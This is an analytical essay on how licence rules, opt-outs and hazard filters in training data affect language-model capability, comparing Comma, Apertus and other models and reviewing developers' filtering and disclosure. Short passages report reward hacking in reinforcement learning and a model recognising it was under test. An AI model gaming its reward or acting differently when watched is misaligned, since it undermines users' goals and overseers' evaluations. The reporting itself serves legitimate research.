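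A comparison with Qwen3 8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, suggests the same conclusion. Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, equivalent to 78 passes over the 460 billion tokens in the cleaned Common Pile. The table applies the 2023 law to those 460 billion tokens.

| Passes | Tokens processed | Equivalent new tokens | Share of Qwen3's 36 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 trillion | 0.46 trillion | 1% |
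| 4 | 1.8 trillion | 1.7 trillion | 5% |
| 16 | 7.4 trillion | 4.8 trillion | 13% |
| No limit | No limit | 7.4 trillion | 20% |

Under the Chinchilla scaling law, training on 1.7 trillion tokens instead of 36 trillion raises the loss by about 0.09, roughly 40 times the increase from honouring opt-outs in a 10-trillion-token corpus. These estimates reflect only the amount of text and don't compare the finished models.

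Collecting more text would help. Common Corpus has about 2 trillion tokens, and if none of them overlapped with the Common Pile, four passes over both would total nearly 10 trillion, though cleaning would reduce that. The supply is also growing. Kandpal and colleagues estimate that about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later. But even if it doubled again, the cleaned Common Pile would have less than a trillion tokens.

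### Restrictions that remove much less text

Most data restrictions leave far more text than a licence rule does. Mohri's filters removed between 50% and 98% of the crawl. The opt-outs that Fan's team honoured covered 8% of tokens, and the hazard filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed between 0.9% and 8.4% of documents in the main phase of pretraining. Mohri's results do not establish that these smaller restrictions must cause large losses of capability as training grows.

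Suppose a developer has just enough text for one pass and opt-outs remove 8% of it. To train for as long as before, the developer must repeat about a twelfth of the remaining text. At the lowest value Chai and Xiong measured for a second pass, repeated text is worth 13% less than new text, so the loss is equivalent to training on about 1% less text. A developer already making four passes would need to make 4.3. Under the 2023 law, the loss would also be about 1%.

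This arithmetic doesn't account for what the removed documents contained. In a simple theory from Mohri and colleagues, a model answers a question by consulting similar examples from its training data. Filtering improves the answer if it removes a larger share of the misleading examples than of the correct ones. A filter that removes nearly everything similar to the question leaves the model without correct examples, however much text remains on other subjects. Hazard filters are designed to do this in the target domain, and may do it by accident in the adjacent domain.

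It is still unclear whether losses in the adjacent domain grow with training. In Fan's experiments, medical pages improved medical scores after 1.7 trillion tokens of training but hardly at all after 100 billion, which would fit a loss that appears only with longer training. The slowdown that Rathi and Radford's filters caused in the target subject increased with model size, reaching 7,000-fold in their largest model. But Glarou and Jaggi found no clear trend in the ratio of biology losses to medical losses across four model sizes. All of these experiments used far less compute than is used to train current commercial models.

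### Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

A developer short of text can generate more with a language model. Mohri and colleagues see two ways this could affect the value of raw web text. If low-quality pages contain useful information, synthetic text would only postpone the point at which they become worth including, because it would make the good text last longer. If those pages mainly keep a model from memorising the good text, synthetic text might do that better. The shuffled documents helped more than random strings did, which is evidence for the first explanation.

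Synthetic text only partly helps a developer avoid unlicensed work, because the model that writes it has usually learned from unlicensed pages. A model trained only on open text could write it instead, but that model can't supply facts it never learned.

Changing the training method might also get more out of limited text. Diffusion language models learn to fill in hidden parts of a text, which change on each pass, instead of always predicting the next token. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) uses the 2023 law to compare the two methods on repeated text and reports that diffusion does better when text is scarce.

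Reinforcement learning has already changed how much depends on pretraining text. In this later stage of training, a model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever earned a high score. When answers can be checked, as in mathematics and programming, this requires tasks and a way to grade them but little new prose. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* estimates that pretraining used 90% to 99% of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act, and describes a shift since then towards synthetic data and reasoning training.

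Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. In the figures that 机器之心 reproduces from his article, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a pretraining loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's combined index of capabilities. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had a higher pretraining loss than GPT-4.5 (0.902 against 0.876) but scored higher on the index (149 against 137). A developer with less text could therefore overtake one with more by investing in reinforcement learning.

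Using reinforcement learning on the restricted model would not remove the capability cost of the restriction, because an unrestricted developer can use it too. The gap would close only if both models ended up equally good despite their different starting points. This seems most plausible for mathematics and code, where a model can practise on an almost unlimited number of problems, and least plausible for factual knowledge about medicine or everyday life, where there is no automatic way to discover a fact missing from the training text.

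Relying more on reinforcement learning may also make models less safe. Kaplan worries that limits on pretraining would push developers towards smaller models with more intensive reinforcement learning, and a shortage of text could have the same effect. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and a flaw in how one of them awards points can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing what the user wants. 机器之心 reports that among four Claude models given the same later training, those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less in automated tests, with misbehavior scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model also showed the most signs of recognizing that it was being tested.

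## Complete models built under data restrictions

On many tests, complete language models trained under data restrictions match unrestricted models about two years older, but none matches the best models of its own size and date. Opt-outs probably account for only a small part of that gap. Training only on openly licensed text has a clearer effect. Models trained this way are worse at everyday common sense, even after long training.

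### What a complete model can show

The largest paired runs on openly licensed text used 1.7 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Most models of that size score close to chance on exam questions and solve almost no mathematics problems, so the runs can't show whether a restriction harms those abilities. A complete model has had enough training to acquire them. It also shows whether a restricted corpus has enough text for a long training run, and how much lost capability the developer can recover in later training.

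However, a developer usually trains only one version of a large model. Without an unrestricted twin, researchers have to compare it with other makers' models, which differ in many ways at once:

difference in score = effect of the data restriction + effects of compute, other data choices, model design, later training and test method

Researchers who compare complete models see only the combined effect of the data restrictions and all the other differences between the models, and these effects can cancel out. A restricted model may match unrestricted ones because its maker included more code, or fall behind because its maker chose a poor learning rate. Release date also matters, since newer models benefit from better methods and usually larger budgets.

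A change in test method can affect a model's score more than a data restriction does. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports a HellaSwag score of 59.8% for the Swiss model Apertus 8B, while *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports 78.8% for the same model. The score for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B also rose, from 60.0% to 79.3%, so the scoring must have changed, not the models. Scores are therefore comparable only within one team's tests.

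### Comma v0.1

Kandpal's team trained two 7-billion-parameter Comma models on the Common Pile, one for 1 trillion tokens and the other for 2 trillion. These models are the main test of openly licensed text at a practical size. The team also trained the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, on the same corpus. Each run ended with a short phase on the better sources, and each final model is the average of ten checkpoints from that phase.

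The team used eleven tests to compare each Comma model with models of similar size trained on a similar number of tokens. Two of the tests, HumanEval and MBPP, measure coding, and a model gets credit for a coding problem if any of its ten attempts works. The averages below, for the two coding tests and for the other nine, are calculated from the paper's scores.

| Model | Training tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA | Nine non-coding tests | Two coding tests | All eleven |
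|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPJ-INCITE | 1 trillion | 27.8 | 70.3 | 76.0 | 56.4 | 13.5 | 48.6 |
| Llama 1 | 1 trillion | 34.8 | 76.2 | 77.2 | 59.9 | 23.9 | 53.4 |
| StableLM | 1 trillion | 45.2 | 75.6 | 77.0 | 59.9 | 27.6 | 54.0 |
| MPT | 1 trillion | 30.2 | 77.6 | 77.3 | 59.7 | 30.3 | 54.3 |
| OpenLLaMA | 1 trillion | 40.3 | 72.6 | 78.0 | 59.8 | 30.8 | 54.5 |
| **Comma** | 1 trillion | 42.4 | 62.6 | 70.8 | 58.9 | 36.0 | 54.7 |
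| OLMo Twin | 2 trillion | 28.2 | 73.4 | 77.9 | 58.0 | 22.9 | 51.6 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 45.8 | 76.2 | 76.7 | 62.1 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| **Comma** | 2 trillion | 49.8 | 64.4 | 72.5 | 60.6 | 42.9 | 57.4 |
| DeepSeekLLM | 2 trillion | 48.5 | 74.1 | 77.8 | 62.2 | 43.5 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 77.0 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 69.1 | 81.0 | 71.3 |

Trained on 2 trillion tokens, Comma averaged 57.4%, ahead of Llama 2 at 55.8% and behind DeepSeekLLM at 58.8%. Its lead over Llama 2 came entirely from the two coding tests. On the other nine tests, Llama 2 averaged 1.5 points higher, almost entirely because of HellaSwag, where it scored 76.2% and Comma scored 64.4%. On the remaining eight, the two models' averages were within about 0.2 points of each other.

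The coding lead is weak evidence of the effect of a licence rule. Program code made up 13% of Comma's main training mix and 17% of the final phase, and Stack Exchange, which has many programming questions, supplied another 13% and 15%. All of that material is openly licensed, so a developer with no restriction could use it too. DeepSeekLLM, which was not restricted to open text, did slightly better than Comma on the coding tests.

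Comma's lead at 1 trillion tokens also depends on averaging its checkpoints, which raised its overall score from 53.6% to 54.7%. Without that step, it would have ranked below StableLM, MPT and OpenLLaMA. Kandpal and colleagues trained two more 7-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens, one with larger batches and the other with the sources in a different order. Before checkpoint averaging, the three models were within 0.3 points of each other overall, but they differed by up to 5.6 points on ARC Challenge. Their HellaSwag scores were low in all three runs, ranging from 60.8% to 62.9%.

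A small training budget can't explain Comma's low scores on HellaSwag and PIQA. Every unrestricted model in the table scored at least 70% on HellaSwag and 76% on PIQA, regardless of maker, date or budget. Llama 2 came within a point of Qwen3 on HellaSwag with one eighteenth as many tokens, and doubling Comma's budget raised its HellaSwag score by only 1.8 points. The most likely cause is a shortage of blogs, tutorials and hobby pages in its training data, which the smaller paired runs also pointed to.

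Comma is also an imperfect test of open licensing. On the model's download page, *Comma v0.1-2T* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025), the team says it used a toxicity tagger to remove problematic text and can't guarantee that all the training text was openly licensed. The team trained the model only on English text and 15 programming languages, so these results don't show how a licence rule would affect a multilingual model.

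### Parity with older models

Kandpal and colleagues describe Comma as comparable to Llama 1 and Llama 2. This fairly summarizes the average scores, but the comparison models date from 2023 and 2024. Since then, developers have become better at filtering web text and have trained models for longer. In the team's own small training runs, the model trained on FineWeb averaged 4.4 points higher than the model trained on the older Pile. A 7-billion-parameter model trained today on 2 trillion tokens of well-filtered web text would probably beat both Llama 2 and Comma.

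The team included Qwen3 8B as a reference for current practice. It averaged 13.9 points more than the better Comma model, with leads of 27 points on MMLU and 38 on the coding tests. By the usual approximation, Alibaba used about 20 times as much compute to train it, and the team cautions that models trained with such different amounts of compute can't be reliably compared.

The licence rule causes part of the difference in compute, because the cleaned Common Pile is too small for a training run as long as Qwen3's. But nobody has trained Comma's architecture on 2 trillion tokens of current web text, so the table doesn't show how much of the 13.9 points comes from the kind of text, the amount of it, or everything else that Alibaba did differently.

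### Apertus

Apertus is a much larger test of honouring opt-outs. ETH Zurich, EPFL (the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne) and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS released it in September 2025 as two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained both on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages, with about 40% of the data in languages other than English. Training the larger model took roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations, about 75 times as many as the longer Comma run.

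Unlike Comma, Apertus was trained mainly on ordinary web pages, most of which have no open licence. Hernández-Cano and colleagues ranked websites by how much text they had contributed to two large web corpora, then took the top million English domains and the top million non-English domains. They downloaded the sites' robots.txt files in January 2025 and removed all text dating back to 2013 from sites that blocked AI crawlers. If they couldn't find a file, they kept the text.

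This removed about 8% of tokens from the English data and 4% from the multilingual data. The 4% figure combines all the other languages, so the share removed could vary widely between them. The overall reduction was roughly 6%, weighted by the shares of English and other languages in training.

The team applied several other rules:

- For nine languages, it removed the 5% of web documents that a classifier rated most toxic. It exempted mathematics, code and the two English collections chosen for educational value, so much of the English text never went through this filter.
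- It replaced email addresses, internet addresses and bank account numbers with markers, except in mathematics and code. This hides personal data without deleting the surrounding document.
- It used only permissively licensed code.
- It ignored the model's predictions for about 2% of tokens, chosen so that the model would not learn long passages word for word. This is a change to training, and the text stayed in the corpus.

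The project did not train an unrestricted Apertus to measure the effect of opt-outs. Its evidence comes from the 1.5-billion-parameter models of Fan's team, which showed almost no data compliance gap on general tests. The finished Apertus models' scores fit that result at one size but not at the other. The general language score in the table is the average of six tests, two of them multilingual.

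| Model, before later training | General language | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 65.8 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4 | 63.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.4 | 71.9 |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5 | 65.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 75.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.8 | 83.3 |

On MMLU, Apertus 8B scored 1.8 points below Llama 3.1 8B, but Apertus 70B scored 10.7 points below Llama's 70-billion-parameter model. Both Apertus models followed the same data rules. The 70B model did not improve as expected near the end of training, when developers lower the learning rate. Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspect that the rate had been too low throughout, but the project's schedule left no time to test other values at that scale. This is a simpler explanation for the wider gap than the data restrictions, although a larger model can learn more from rare text and might lose more when that text is missing.

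### Apertus 1.5

The successor, Apertus 1.5, appeared in October 2026. Xu and colleagues started from the finished 8B and 70B models and continued pretraining them on about 4 trillion and 2 trillion more tokens, respectively. They also trained them to understand images and speech. About 2.4 trillion of the 8B model's new tokens and 1.1 trillion of the 70B's came from text-only data.

The opt-out rule stayed the same for text and now also covers images and audio when a dataset records the web page they came from. The team could not apply opt-outs to datasets that record only the address of the server that stores each image. In MINT-1T, a collection of web pages with images, the rule removed about 2% of the data. The team also considered keeping only pages from sites whose robots.txt file was on record, which would have discarded about 96%. In this dataset, how a developer treats sites with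 no known preference therefore affects the amount of data left far more than how many owners object.

The Apertus team excluded noncommercial, research-only and share-alike parts of the collections it reviewed, and used no paywalled sources. But it included a lot of text written by other developers' models. In later training, it used worked reasoning from Kimi-K2.6, Qwen3.6, Gemma 4 and MiniMax-M2.7, along with published collections of such reasoning. In the mathematics collections, 60% to 90% of the problems came with such reasoning. Like MixtureVitae, Apertus may therefore have benefited indirectly from text that its own rules excluded.

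The table compares the models before later training, so it excludes most of the effect of this borrowed reasoning. OLMo 3 and Marin are fully open, meaning their makers publish the training data and methods. The makers of Llama and Qwen publish the finished models but not the data.

| Model | General language | MMLU | Reasoning, mathematics and code | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 8B | 66.9 | 59.3 | 34.0 | 50.3 |
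| Apertus 1.5 8B | 66.6 | 62.9 | 53.1 | 49.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 61.9 | 59.4 | 54.8 | 40.5 |
| Marin 8B | 67.1 | 62.6 | 43.4 | 43.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.6 | 60.7 | 45.5 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 69.6 | 76.7 | 71.9 | 48.3 |
| Apertus 1.0 70B | 68.1 | 61.8 | 42.6 | 52.7 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 69.8 | 67.0 | 58.3 | 52.3 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 67.7 | 71.4 | 67.5 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 73.3 | 84.9 | 82.8 | 53.6 |

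Apertus 1.5 8B matches or beats the fully open models of its size on most of these measures, and is well ahead of them in other languages. Qwen3.5 9B, an open-weight model from the same year, leads it by 13.8 points on MMLU and 18.8 on reasoning, mathematics and code. The 70B model is further behind, scoring 17.9 points lower on MMLU than Qwen3.5 27B, which has less than half as many parameters.

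The finished assistants show a similar gap, except in following instructions. With step-by-step thinking switched off, Apertus 1.5 8B met all the requirements of 87.1% of prompts on IFEval, a test of precise instructions, compared with 84.3% for Qwen3.5 9B. It trailed Qwen on MMLU (70.5% to 83.7%), on competition mathematics in MATH-500 (51.2% to 87.2%), and on HumanEval (68.8% to 88.3%).

### How much of the gap the data rules could explain

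The improvement between the two Apertus releases is the best evidence that opt-outs aren't the main obstacle. The 8B model's average on reasoning, mathematics and code rose by 19 points, and its HumanEval score rose from 48.6% to 81.8%, while the project kept its opt-out rule. The new training mix had more mathematics and code, especially near the end, so the earlier weakness came largely from which permitted data the team had chosen.

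Later training probably accounts for much of the remaining difference in mathematics. Before that training, Apertus 1.5 8B and OLMo 3 7B, another fully open model, had similar scores for reasoning, mathematics and code. Afterwards, Apertus with thinking switched on solved 22.9% of the problems from AIME 2024, a US mathematics contest for school students, while OLMo solved 74.2%. The stages after the first round of fine-tuning raised the Apertus 8B model's average on 37 tests from 47.3% to 55.0%.

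Later training can't explain the gap in knowledge as easily, because Qwen3.5 was already far ahead on MMLU before that training. Compute may explain part of the lead. Apertus 1.5 8B processed about 17 trillion tokens of text over both releases. If Alibaba trained Qwen3.5 on at least the 36 trillion tokens it used for Qwen3, the Chinchilla law predicts that Apertus's smaller token count would raise its loss by about 0.015, roughly eight times the effect of losing 8% of its text to opt-outs.

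If the small losses in Fan's and Longpre's paired runs carried over to an 8-billion-parameter model, Apertus's opt-out and toxicity filters would account for perhaps one or two points of the 13.8-point gap on MMLU. This is a rough guess, because larger models could have learned more from the pages the filters removed.

The other fully open models are about as far behind Qwen3.5 as Apertus is. OLMo 3 7B and Marin 8B scored 59.4% and 62.6% on MMLU, so Apertus's own rules don't seem to put it at a disadvantage relative to them. All three projects may be held back by publishing their training data, because a team that does so can't easily include pirated books, private records or text bought under a confidential licence. Hernández-Cano and colleagues point to allegations that makers of open-weight models have trained on illegally obtained material. Fan's runs compared two versions of a public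 web corpus, so they did not measure what a developer loses by giving up such sources. That loss could explain more of the knowledge gap than the opt-outs do.

Apertus's focus on many languages also lowers its English scores somewhat, because training on other languages leaves less for English. But the 8B model beats Qwen3.5 9B on the multilingual average. A developer without data restrictions could also choose to serve speakers of more languages in this way.

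The 70B model had further problems. Moving from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised Apertus 1.5's MMLU score by only 4.1 points, while OLMo 3 gained 12.0 points between 7 and 32 billion. Xu's team got better results in trial runs when it doubled the original learning rate, which supports the earlier suspicion that the original rate was too low. The team then stopped the 70B run after half the planned tokens to free computers for its next model. These decisions account for part of the gap between Apertus 70B and Qwen, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to respecting opt-outs.

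### Image models

Kandpal and colleagues cite CommonCanvas, a collection of Creative Commons images for training image generators, as a forerunner of their text corpus. CommonCanvas showed that a large collection of permitted images was possible, but we can't tell from its size alone how much quality a generator loses by training only on those images.

Apertus 1.5 provides more recent measurements, but they cover image understanding, not generation. Its opt-out and licence rules for training data are also looser than allowing only Creative Commons images. The 8B model scored 59.2% on GQA, which asks about everyday photographs, close to the 61.6% of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 8B. The gap was much larger on InfoVQA, which asks about infographics, where Apertus scored 53.0% and Qwen 83.6%.

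Xu and colleagues attribute the weakness in reading text mainly to how the model represents images. Their method uses a quarter as many tokens per image as an alternative they tested, and it blurs fine detail, especially lettering. The data restriction may have contributed, but a model that represents small print poorly would struggle with infographics even with unrestricted training data.

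## What developers have adopted, declined and been compelled to do

Developers routinely remove sexual content and personal data from their training text, and several large companies say their crawlers obey opt-outs. The leading developers also train on text that isn't openly licensed. OpenAI has filtered hazardous knowledge out of the training data for at least two models, while Anthropic tested such filtering and chose other safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. These choices give some idea of which capability losses developers will accept, but companies publish so little about their training data that outsiders often can't tell whether a filter removed 0.1% of the text or 10%.

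### Routine filtering and how little developers disclose

Reflection released Beam, its first open-weight model, in November 2026. The company removed sexual content, scrubbed sensitive personal information from all the pretraining data, and deleted duplicate passages, which models tend to memorise. The *Beam Model Technical Report* mentions no filter for weapons knowledge among these steps, and the company left "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future training.

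Reflection describes its safety filtering in one paragraph, without figures, but describes its quality filtering in far more detail. It started with 100.8 trillion tokens of English web text. Removing near-duplicates left 47.0 trillion, simple rules cut that to 14.9 trillion, and a classifier cut it to 6.7 trillion. Reflection also tested changes to its data on a series of smaller models, measured the results as compute saved or lost, and treated differences below 5% as noise. Such a test could have missed a safety filter that wasted 4% of the training compute, so a developer may accept a small loss without knowing it.

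Other open-weight developers disclose even less. Casper and colleagues checked whether the developers of ten of the most downloaded language models of 2025 had reported choosing or filtering data for safety. IBM devoted a section of its Granite 3.3 report to the subject. OpenAI, NVIDIA and Microsoft each wrote about a paragraph, and Alibaba and Google each wrote one to three sentences. The developers of the other four models, including DeepSeek-R1, did not mention it. Some of the six accounts concerned later training, not pretraining. Developers may filter data without reporting it, so the survey gives only a lower limit on how many do.

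Anthropic's descriptions of its data filtering have hardly changed in over a year. In its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic wrote that it had used "several data cleaning and filtering methods", including deduplication and classification, but did not say what the classifiers looked for. It used almost the same words for the more recent Claude Sonnet 5.5. The 2025 passage, which also lists the kinds of sources Anthropic used, was enough to earn the company a point in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* for disclosing how it acquires data. The report is part of a project that scores developers on openness.

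Stella Biderman, the executive director of EleutherAI, told *Fortune* that companies keep quiet about pretraining to protect their competitive position and to avoid copyright claims (Goldman, 2025, *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*). Concern about copyright claims makes safety filtering harder to study, because a developer that publishes exactly what it removed also reveals something about what it had collected, which copyright owners could use in court.

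### OpenAI's reused filter

OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. In the model card, which Goldman quotes, the company wrote that it had filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". It reused a filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material that it had built for GPT-4o.

Reusing the filter spared OpenAI the work of designing a new one. The filter also mattered more for gpt-oss than for GPT-4o, because OpenAI runs GPT-4o on its own servers, where it can monitor requests and block answers. Anyone who downloads gpt-oss can remove such controls, but would have to train the model further to teach it what the filter removed.

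OpenAI's choice shows that a commercial developer will filter hazardous text even when no law specifically requires it. The amount of capability the company was prepared to lose is unknown, because it did not publish the share of text removed or compare the model with an unfiltered one. The loss may have been close to zero, since OpenAI's own later tests reportedly found the filter ineffective, and a filter too weak to remove the target knowledge probably does little damage to neighbouring subjects.

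### Claude Opus 4

It is less clear whether Anthropic used such a filter for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. One participant in a 2026 online discussion wrote that the company had filtered some weapons-related text from the model's training data, reportedly to keep the model below the threshold for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). ASL-3 is a set of stronger protections that Anthropic's policy requires once a model can significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or make such weapons.

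Anthropic's published accounts do not confirm this. The system card's description of training data does not mention weapons. A table in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) matches each requirement for using the model safely with the measures that meet it. These measures include classifiers that screen conversations, later monitoring, rewards for reporting weaknesses, and exemptions for vetted users, but not data filtering.

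If Anthropic did filter the data, the model still learned enough to cause concern. The company gave small groups of people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only ordinary internet resources scored an average of 25%, while those who could also use Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, or 2.53 times as high. Anthropic had judged that an improvement of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that a fivefold improvement would add significant risk. It considered the result too close to 2.8 to rule out the need for ASL-3 protections, so it activated them as a precaution.

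The way Anthropic defines the danger makes filtering less attractive. The company gives the model search and research tools when it tests biological knowledge, so a filtered model could look up some of what it had not learned. Anthropic worries mainly about long projects in which someone needs repeated help, and its protections are not designed to stop people from getting single, widely available facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin. Removing documents about such facts would do little to prevent a model from helping someone plan an experiment or find out why it failed.

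### Why Anthropic decided against filtering

Anthropic decided that filtering training data was not the right fit for chemical and biological weapons, although an August 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues at the company had made the method look promising. Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, explained the decision on X in 2026.

Wei acknowledged that filtering has an unusual advantage, because if a model doesn't know how to help with a weapon, it matters much less whether someone tricks it into answering or steals a copy. But Anthropic found that removing only text directly about chemical and biological weapons had a relatively small effect on what models could do in those fields. Broader filters gave mixed results. Wei thought that more research could have improved them, but that success would probably require removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry. That would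 make the models much less useful to scientists, and Anthropic was not sure the reduction in risk would be worth it.

He also expected filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic had tried filtering data related to this ability too, but that didn't give it enough assurance against misuse. The company preferred its classifiers, which it can update when someone finds a new way around them. Wei left open whether filtering might be useful for other purposes, such as keeping a model from reading papers about how developers plan to control it.

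The capability loss in Wei's argument is a prediction. He gave no scores for the broad filters and didn't say how much biology they removed. The medical experiments described earlier support the direction of his claim, although medicine is a much larger subject to filter out than weapons knowledge.

Participants in the discussion argued that even a perfect filter would leave dangerous information within reach of a model that can search the web. A developer would therefore need to train the model not to misuse search, or monitor what it does. If those measures work, the argument goes, they also protect against dangerous knowledge stored in the model, so the filter is unnecessary.

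This argument assumes that the other measures are always switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms it uses to collect human feedback. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Vetting reduced the danger, and the gap is not evidence that anyone misused the models. But a gap like this couldn't have switched off a filter on the training data, because filtering would have affected every copy of the model. The risk is also higher than when Claude Opus 4 came out, because Anthropic now treats several Claude models as able to give the kind of help the ASL-3 threshold describes.

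Anthropic has since called filtering "a blunt instrument", because it produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. Its researchers have also worked on the removable modules described earlier, which avoid that limit. This suggests that Anthropic mainly objects to filtering because it removes knowledge for every user.

### O'Brien's reply

Kyle O'Brien, a lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed Wei's account but thought it left out too much to settle the matter. He asked how much related but harmless knowledge Anthropic had lost for each reduction in dangerous ability, and whether its filter was a simple word list or had several stages. He also asked whether the tests resembled textbook exams or practical tasks set by experts, and whether the company had run all the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

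The answers could considerably change the estimated loss of capability. O'Brien stressed the choice of replacement text, which had seemed to matter in his own team's runs. If Anthropic replaced biology papers with ordinary web pages, or with nothing, that would have made its broad filters look more damaging than they had to be. O'Brien agreed that it would be hard to make simple filters precise, but thought nobody yet knew how precise a good one could be.

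He also proposed training two versions of a model. The developer would filter the pretraining data and give more than 99% of users the resulting model, which might know as much biology as a first-year doctoral student. The developer would then train a copy on the removed text for registered biologists. Most users would lose little, since few people ask research-level questions about pathogens. The developer would pay for the extra training and for running a second model, and scientists who could not or would not register would bear most of the remaining loss.

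Anthropic already does something similar without a second model, by exempting some organisations from parts of its classifiers after checking that they are legitimate, have basic security and have followed its rules in the past. For a company that controls access to its models, O'Brien's plan would therefore mainly add protection against people who evade the classifiers or steal the model.

O'Brien pointed out that the case for filtering is stronger when anyone can download the model. Yet Reflection did not report a weapons filter for Beam and relied on training the model to refuse. In the company's tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests but also failed to comply with 18.5% of harmless ones. Beam probably fails less often in ordinary use, because the test covers sensitive subjects. Even so, this is a more visible loss of usefulness than any hazard filter has caused in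 a published general test.

Reflection judged risk by how much danger Beam would add to that already posed by comparable open-weight models, which may explain the choice. On a test of molecular biology, Beam scored 48.5%, well above the 33% that is enough to beat the median expert, but seven of the other twelve models scored higher. Using this and other tests, Reflection rated the added biological risk as limited. By this reasoning, no developer has much incentive to give up capability while similar unfiltered models are available.

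Cost alone doesn't explain why there isn't better evidence. Another participant estimated that training a 6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens costs about $20,000. Studying how the losses grow with model size would take many such runs and some much larger ones. Anthropic and OpenAI have the computers to do this. O'Brien said that EleutherAI and another group, Geodesic Research, wanted to do it but lacked the computers.

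### The European duty to respect opt-outs

A 2019 European directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for analysis, unless the owner has reserved that right. For material published online, the owner must do so in machine-readable form. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The record of enforcement is therefore short, and most current practice predates any real threat of a fine.

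In December 2025 an appeal court in Hamburg considered what counts as an opt-out when it rejected a photographer's claim against LAION, the organisation behind the LAION-5B image dataset. The website that hosted his picture had banned automated copying in its terms of use, but the court was not persuaded that machines could read such a ban in 2021, when LAION made its copy. Language models can now read written terms. If courts required developers to obey these too, honouring opt-outs would remove much more text from training data.

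Developers can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they meet their duties. The code's copyright chapter commits signatories to following robots.txt. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

The AI Act also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, shows how little such a summary can reveal. Anthropic ticked the box for more than 10 trillion tokens of text, the highest available, so the true figure could be 11 trillion or 100 trillion. For the most relevant websites it had crawled, it listed categories such as technical documentation and mathematics sites, and domain endings such as ".com" and ".org".

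Anthropic says that its crawler, ClaudeBot, follows robots.txt "where appropriate" and respects paywalls and passwords. When asked on the form how the suppliers of outside datasets had handled opt-outs, Anthropic again described only ClaudeBot. It also trained on Common Crawl, whose archive includes pages collected before their owners opted out. The Apertus team removed such pages, but Anthropic does not say whether it did.

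### Copyright claims, licences and a settlement

OpenAI argued against relying on permission alone in written evidence to a House of Lords committee. It said that because copyright covers almost everything people write, "it would be impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". It added that training on public-domain books and drawings over a century old might be an interesting experiment but would not produce models that met people's needs. The evidence attracted wide attention in January 2024.

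The first claim is hard to dispute, but copyrighted text can be used with permission. Wikipedia, for example, is copyrighted under a licence that allows reuse. The comparison with century-old books also understates what is available, since much of the Common Pile is recent. But the Comma models trained on it fall well short of leading models, which supports a weaker version of OpenAI's claim, that a developer using only the openly licensed text collected so far would fall behind.

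Developers have bought licences for some of their training data. OpenAI made agreements with the Associated Press in 2023 and with the *Financial Times* and News Corp in 2024. News Corp's deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years, according to its own newspaper, the *Wall Street Journal*. Amazon reached an agreement with the *New York Times* in 2025, while the newspaper was suing OpenAI and Microsoft. Anthropic reports that it has commercial licences for text and images but doesn't name the sellers.

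These payments are a poor guide to how much the text improves a model. Many of the agreements also let a chatbot display current articles, which is valuable regardless of how the model was trained. Removing news sites hardly changed the scores of the small models that Fan's team trained, so developers more likely signed the news deals to avoid lawsuits and provide up-to-date answers than to raise benchmark scores.

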